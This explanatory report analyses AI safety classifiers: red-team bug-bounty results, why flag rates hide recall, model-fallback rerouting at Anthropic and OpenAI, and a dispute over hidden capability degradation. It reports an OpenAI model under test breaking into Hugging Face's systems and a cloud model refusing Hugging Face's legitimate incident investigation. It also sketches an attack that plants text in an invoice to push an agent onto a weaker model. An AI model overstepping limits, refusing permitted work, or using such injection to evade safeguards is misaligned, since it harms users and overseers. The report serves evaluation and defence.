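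The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are combined. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older system's rate. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in their favour only about 4% of the time. All three systems read the request and the response together, so the result supports the idea that this helps, but it does not show that the final system is more secure than the other two.

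These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they are not. One skilled person may make thousands of related attempts before succeeding, so the true uncertainty is greater.

The conditions also changed between tests. The older system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two Claude Opus 4, and the final one Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the difference in models matters little for the first two systems, because earlier work found that security depends mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with their grading criteria. It also stopped charging attempts against a limited credit and raised the top reward to $35,000. Sample questions and larger rewards probably helped testers succeed, which would make the newer systems look less secure than they are. Free access may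 have encouraged more casual attempts, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities per thousand and make those systems look more secure.

Even the count of attempts depends on the system under test. The researchers counted only testers who had more than 5% of their requests refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. A stricter classifier refuses more requests, so more testers pass the 5% threshold and the count rises.

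The time an attack takes is another measure of security. Four attacks on the older system obtained answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. They took an average of 27 hours, by the testers' own estimates. One attack on the exchange classifier achieved this, after 100 hours. No one in the paid programme achieved it against the two-stage cascade, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

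No such attack succeeded against the final system in about 1,736 hours of testing. At 95% confidence, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about one success per 580 hours, which is about a week of full-time work for fifteen people. A determined group could therefore still succeed, especially if it was more skilled than the average tester in the programme.

The researchers also found that bugs in the software around a classifier could let attacks through even if the classifier was sound. They recommend testing the whole system and repeating human red-teaming, because a team that relies on synthetic tests may improve its scores on those tests without improving much else.

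### Why a low flag rate is not a low error rate

Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% flag rate in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. They compare it with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, a drop of almost 90%. But Anthropic's later implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% (see the table above), and the new rate is about a third lower than that. According to a caption in the paper, the refusal rates of all four systems come from the first week after deployment, but the main text gives a period of a month, so the four rates may cover different periods and traffic.

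A flag rate counts correct and mistaken flags together and leaves out missed violations. Suppose two checks each examine a million requests, 100 of which break the policy:

| | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 90 | 10 |
| Permitted requests flagged | 410 | 490 |
| Flag rate | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Recall | 90% | 10% |
| Precision | 18% | 2% |

Check A is far better, but a company that looked only at the flag rate could not tell them apart. A broken check that flagged nothing would have the lowest possible flag rate.

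The drop from the older design probably means the final system stops fewer legitimate users. But the paper reports no labels for the flagged requests, so it does not show how many were flagged by mistake.

The published figures are not comparable enough to rank the two systems. OpenAI reports recall on difficult cases but no flag rate for its monitor, while Anthropic reports a flag rate and red-team results but no recall on a comparable set. The systems also differ in their first stage, which recognises subjects in OpenAI's system and looks for attempts to get past the safeguards in Anthropic's.

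An average flag rate also doesn't show how flags are distributed among users. A rate of 0.05% is one flag per 2,000 requests, but a classifier for biological weapons is unlikely to flag a question about a double charge in March. If life scientists sent 1% of the traffic and received all the flags, the system would stop 5% of their requests.

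## Evidence from live products that reroute flagged requests

A guardrail can send a flagged request to another model instead of blocking it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that sent flagged requests to its next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is open only to vetted organisations. At the launch, Anthropic argued that a reply from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal. The arrangement is based on the assumption that the danger comes from the strongest model's extra capability, so a weaker model can safely attempt the same request.

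### How the category selects a model

Suppose the support company's technical agent runs on Fable 5.2, a later version. A customer uploads a log file from a router that is behaving oddly and asks whether somebody has broken into it. If the company has turned on default fallback in Anthropic's API, a flagged request goes through these steps:

1. One of Fable's classifiers declines the request under the category "cyber".
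2. The API selects the model that Anthropic recommends for that category. If there is none, the refusal stands.
3. The API runs the same request on the recommended model, here Opus 4.8. That model has its own safeguards and may decline too.
4. The company receives a single response. Its model field names the model that answered, and a separate block records which model declined, which one took over and the category.

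A company can instead name up to three fallback models, which the API tries in order. Only a classifier's refusal triggers the fallback, so the API still returns server errors from Fable. If the fallback model is overloaded, the company gets the original refusal. Anthropic therefore advises companies to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model for the refusals they expect.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* give the current rules:

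| Subject of the flagged request | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Frontier AI development | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No such classifier |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

These rules have changed since launch, when requests that looked like attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model also fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic now blocks outright attempts to extract Fable's reasoning. A company should therefore check the model field in each response rather than assume it knows which model answered.

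In Anthropic's apps, switching is on by default. The user sees a notice, and a label on the response names the model that wrote it. If users turn switching off, a flag pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. API customers receive only the refusal unless they opt in to switching.

The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, web search results, memory and data from connected services. So the log file may trigger the flag even if the customer's question about her router is harmless.

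An attacker could exploit this rerouting by planting text in an invoice that resembles a request for malware, pushing the billing agent onto a weaker model that might be easier to manipulate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 resisted attacks on agents about as well as Opus 4.8, so switching to Opus 4.8 would probably have gained an attacker little. The risk would be greater if a company chose a much weaker model as its fallback. If the company set no fallback, the planted text could stop the agent.

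### What happens on later turns

After a fallback, the API records which model answered and sends later turns of the same conversation straight to it, as long as fallback is also turned on for those turns. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It avoids rerunning Fable on a conversation that its classifiers would probably decline again.

The API keeps this decision for about an hour. It stores the model's name and a hash, a short code computed from the conversation so far, but not the messages. Anthropic does not guarantee this behaviour, so the API may try Fable again at any time. The apps instead keep the conversation on Opus until the user switches back, and the switch may not last, because the message that caused the flag is still in the conversation.

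Sticky routing can make a company's logs misleading. Suppose a classifier flags the second turn of a ten-turn conversation. Opus may then answer turns two through ten, but only the second contains a fallback block, since no model declined the others. A company that counts fallback blocks would record one affected turn instead of nine. Those nine may include harmless questions that Fable would have answered.

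If a classifier intervenes while Fable is streaming a response, the fallback model receives the text written so far and continues from there, so a single answer can contain text from two models. If the response is not streamed, the API discards Fable's partial text and the fallback model starts over.

### OpenAI's rerouting in Codex

OpenAI used a similar arrangement in Codex, its coding agent, in early 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the model refuses clearly malicious requests, and separate classifiers send other high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no figure.

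OpenAI's rerouting could apply to a user's whole account, whereas Anthropic's fallback applies only to the conversation. A developer whose security work had triggered OpenAI's classifiers could therefore also get the weaker model for unrelated work. Affected users could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity, and OpenAI planned to switch from account-level to request-level checks in most cases.

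OpenAI announced the classifiers on February 5 in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), but the code for a warning in Codex dates from February 16. According to Matin's *add(core): safety check downgrade warning* (2026), the software compares the model that the server reports with the one the user requested and shows one warning per turn if they differ. Some users may therefore have received answers from GPT-5.2 without a notice in the first days.

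In June 2026, OpenAI told users whose requests needed additional checks that they could choose to retry with a faster and possibly less capable model. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, which covers ChatGPT, Codex and the API, now describes only a delay, not a switch to another model. After the delay, the answer either continues or does not appear. OpenAI does not state there that it has ended rerouting for older models.

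In OpenAI's API, suspicious cybersecurity traffic can lead to a cyber_policy error or a temporary loss of access. OpenAI invites customers to appeal if they need access back before a seven-day period ends. A support agent would be much worse off losing its model for a week than receiving weaker answers for an hour.

### Access for vetted users

Both companies also relax their checks for vetted customers, so the outcome of a request can depend on who sends it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a request for code that demonstrates a published software vulnerability. An ordinary user gets a safety notice or a refusal with safer suggestions, while a verified defender gets the code. If the defender asks to run the code against a live website, the same model declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for a smaller group,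 proceeds.

The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. With Daybreak Blue, several general models refuse fewer requests for defensive work, such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red requires stronger verification and adds specialised models for authorised attacks on a client's systems. The newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards under Blue, so defenders on that tier must choose between the newest models and looser checks.

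Even after approval, the reduced safeguards stay off until an administrator, and then the user or the software, turns them on. OpenAI also prohibits their use in products that serve outside customers. The support company's security staff could apply, but its technical agent could not use Daybreak to answer the customer with the router.

Anthropic's equivalent programme for cybersecurity covers some Opus and Sonnet models but not Opus 5.5. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers access to Mythos 5.1, with safeguards designed for professional biology. These programmes partly address false positives, because a reviewer can ask for proof of permission that the request itself doesn't include.

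### The dispute over hidden safeguards

Anthropic originally planned to treat one subject differently. The first version of Fable 5's system card described safeguards against requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage. Users would not see these safeguards, and Fable would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would instead make Fable's own answers less effective, using one of three kinds of method:

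- changing the prompt before the model reads it
- applying steering vectors, which shift the model's internal values in a chosen direction
- fine-tuning a small number of the model's parameters

With such safeguards, the model field would still have read "Fable 5", correctly, while the answer was deliberately worse.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, those affected would have received weakened responses to at least 30% of their requests. The real share was probably lower, because AI developers tend to be heavy users.

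Anthropic said it imposed the restriction to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. According to a statement quoted by Willison, the company hid the restriction because invisible safeguards can be "targeted more narrowly", which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

That argument is plausible, because attackers who get no feedback cannot easily work out what a narrow classifier flags. But a user who receives a weakened answer by mistake does not know to report it, so hiding the safeguard would have removed one of the main ways to find out whether false positives were rare.

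Critics quoted in Goldman (2026), *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, objected to both the secrecy and the restriction. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose research access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the move strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, feared it would hold back medical researchers whose work involves AI.

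Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that the policy would not slow frontier AI development, since Anthropic could keep using its best model for its own research. He proposed instead that the leading laboratory should not use its top model for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access to it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

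*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a system card review on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but calls its initial approach a serious mistake.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days, though it kept the restriction itself. It apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did for cybersecurity and biology. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The warning follows from its earlier argument, because a safeguard that people can probe needs a wider margin.

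Visible rerouting can also anger users. In September 2025, ChatGPT began to move emotionally sensitive conversations to more cautious models. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes complaints from people who had paid for a particular model. OpenAI defended the switch as temporary and said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, according to DigitPatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities*. Users who did not ask could miss the change, which is a good reason to label each response with the model that produced it.

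### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic has published more figures about its fallback than OpenAI has about rerouting in Codex, but each one counts something different.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Under 5% | Fable 5 sessions in which a safeguard triggered |
| June 30 | Over 99% | Cases of one known bypass technique that a new classifier blocks |
| August 7 | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks in Anthropic's testing |
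| September 1 | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent |

Only the first figure is a flag rate. Anthropic published it on launch day and attributed it to "early data", so it must come largely from use before the general release. It is also a share of sessions, which can each contain many requests. If a session had 20 requests and flags were independent, flagging 5% of sessions would mean flagging about 0.26% of requests. That is roughly five times the 0.05% in the shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5, where the classifier covered only weapons. This estimate is rough because flags cluster in certain kinds of work.

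Three days after Fable 5 launched, a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend it for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic restored the model on July 1 with a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

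The 99% resembles a recall figure, but only for one technique that Anthropic already knew about and had trained the classifier to stop.

Anthropic also explained that many of these mistakes are deliberate. Its classifiers have a "safety margin" of requests that the company knows are likely benign but blocks anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Fable 5 had the largest margin of any launch so far. A flag inside the margin is a false positive to the user, even though the classifier worked as its engineers intended. Anyone publishing a false positive rate would need to state whether it counts these flags.

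### The changes in August and September

At launch, the biology classifier blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says researchers narrowed it by rewriting its constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. They also consulted experts, created new training data from the revised rules and retrained it. Questions about lab results and symptoms should now rarely trigger the classifier, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do.

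In August, Anthropic described the 85% reduction as a fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the same percentage to fallbacks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These would be the same measurement only if nearly all the earlier biology-related fallbacks had come from such requests.

Neither version shows how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful, and the new one flags 150. Flags fall by 85% whether those 150 include all 50 harmful requests or only 30. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but published no rate.

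The September figure for cybersecurity, a 60% reduction, reflects both a better classifier and a looser policy. Fable 5.1 may now search for software vulnerabilities, but not write code to exploit them. Requests to scan a program for weaknesses, which were correctly flagged under the old policy, are now allowed, so some of the reduction would have occurred even if the classifier had not become more accurate. Anthropic acknowledges that the policy change contributed to the reduction but does not say by how much.

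### Reports from users

Individual reports indicate who is affected but not how often. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a routing company, whose users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. Perla sells a way to switch between models, so his customers are probably more willing to switch than most users.

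Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The LessWrong reviewer, however, had hardly encountered the classifiers. Both accounts can be accurate, because the chance of being flagged depends so much on a person's work.

Security professionals have the strongest practical complaint. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), published by Cisco's security research group Talos, describes an incident in July in which an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, and the model refused. Moving the work to GLM-5.2, an open model with fewer restrictions, delayed the company's response.

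Bianco does not establish whether a classifier or the model itself refused, and it made little difference to the investigators. Hugging Face had the expertise to switch models quickly, but many companies would not have it. Bianco advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to have an alternative ready. Switching to such an alternative works in the opposite direction from Anthropic's fallback, because the new model is less restricted and not necessarily less capable.

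Developers have complained about Codex too. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) treats false positives as a problem users need to understand, alongside rerouting and vetted access. The forum posts described earlier, about mistaken cyber-abuse warnings, are about the same product but a different penalty. None of these reports comes from a random sample, and nobody outside the companies can check most of them against the original requests.

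### Why live use has not produced a recall figure

Flag rates leave out the harmful requests that a check missed, and complaints come almost entirely from people it stopped. Someone who gets dangerous help from Fable sees no notice and has no reason to report the failure, so these misses would go uncounted even if every complaint were accurate.

The provider could estimate recall by labelling a sample of unflagged traffic. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of traffic on Fable and Mythos models partly to find new attacks and reduce false positives, so it had the data for such a study, at least before it began to offer some business customers an exemption. Because harmful requests are rare, a random sample would have to be very large. A provider could instead sample more heavily from traffic it expects to be harmful, such as requests from accounts with earlier flags, but it would have to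 correct for the uneven sampling.

### When a weaker answer is better than a refusal

Fallback works best when the second model is good enough for the task. Opus 4.8 can probably explain a router log as well as the customer needs, and she gets her answer in one step. A refusal would leave her without an answer, even though she did nothing wrong.

A mistaken flag also wastes less of users' time with fallback than with a refusal. If a refusal wastes ten minutes and a weaker answer wastes two, a provider using fallback can make five times as many mistakes for the same total time wasted. That makes a broad classifier more tempting. When a flag is correct, fallback protects less than a block would, because someone seeking help with an attack still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 provides.

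A refusal is better than a fallback answer when the user needs the stronger model's ability and could easily overlook a worse answer. For example, a biologist who asks about a protein design may not notice an error in Opus 5's reply that Fable would have avoided. After a refusal, the biologist would know to apply for vetted access or consult a specialist. A refusal is also better for a company that has tested its refund agent on only one model. The company can leave fallback off for that agent, or test a second model and allow fallback only to that one.

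Long agent tasks need more care because the rerouting label is easy to miss. A person in a chat sees the notice, but a program that runs overnight may record only the final result. If the program ignores the model field, the company running it could mistakenly attribute a drop in quality to its own code.

### How fallback affects tests

When a model has a fallback, its benchmark score can reflect the work of more than one model. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5, which used Opus 4.8 as its fallback, led Opus 4.8 by four points on an independent index of AI capability. On any task that triggered the classifiers, Fable 5's score partly reflected Opus 4.8's work.

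Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the strong model would solve 60% of them and the weaker model 40%, and the classifiers flag 10 tasks at random. The score is about 60 without safeguards, 58 if the weaker model takes over the flagged tasks, and 54 if each flagged task counts as a failure. The 58 is the relevant score for a customer who will have fallback turned on, and the 60 is relevant for a researcher who wants to know what the strong model can do.

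Anthropic used more than one of these methods to score Fable 5.1. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, a task scored zero if the safeguards intervened. On most of the other tests, Opus 4.8 completed flagged cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 completed flagged biology tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 60.9%. The two are the same model with different safeguards, so the gap of about five points roughly measures how much the safeguards lowered the score on that test, although some of it may be chance.

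Digital Applied (2026) notes that Anthropic reported no ProgramBench result for Fable 5 because the test involves reconstructing a compiled program, which triggers the cybersecurity classifiers.

Tests of a model's behaviour are even easier to spoil. A researcher studying how Fable responds to dangerous requests would send the prompts most likely to be rerouted to Opus, and could mistakenly report Opus's behaviour as Fable's. Running each prompt in a new conversation with fallback off avoids this and lets the researcher count refusals separately. This precaution would not have worked with June's hidden safeguards, because no field in the response would have shown whether an answer had been weakened.
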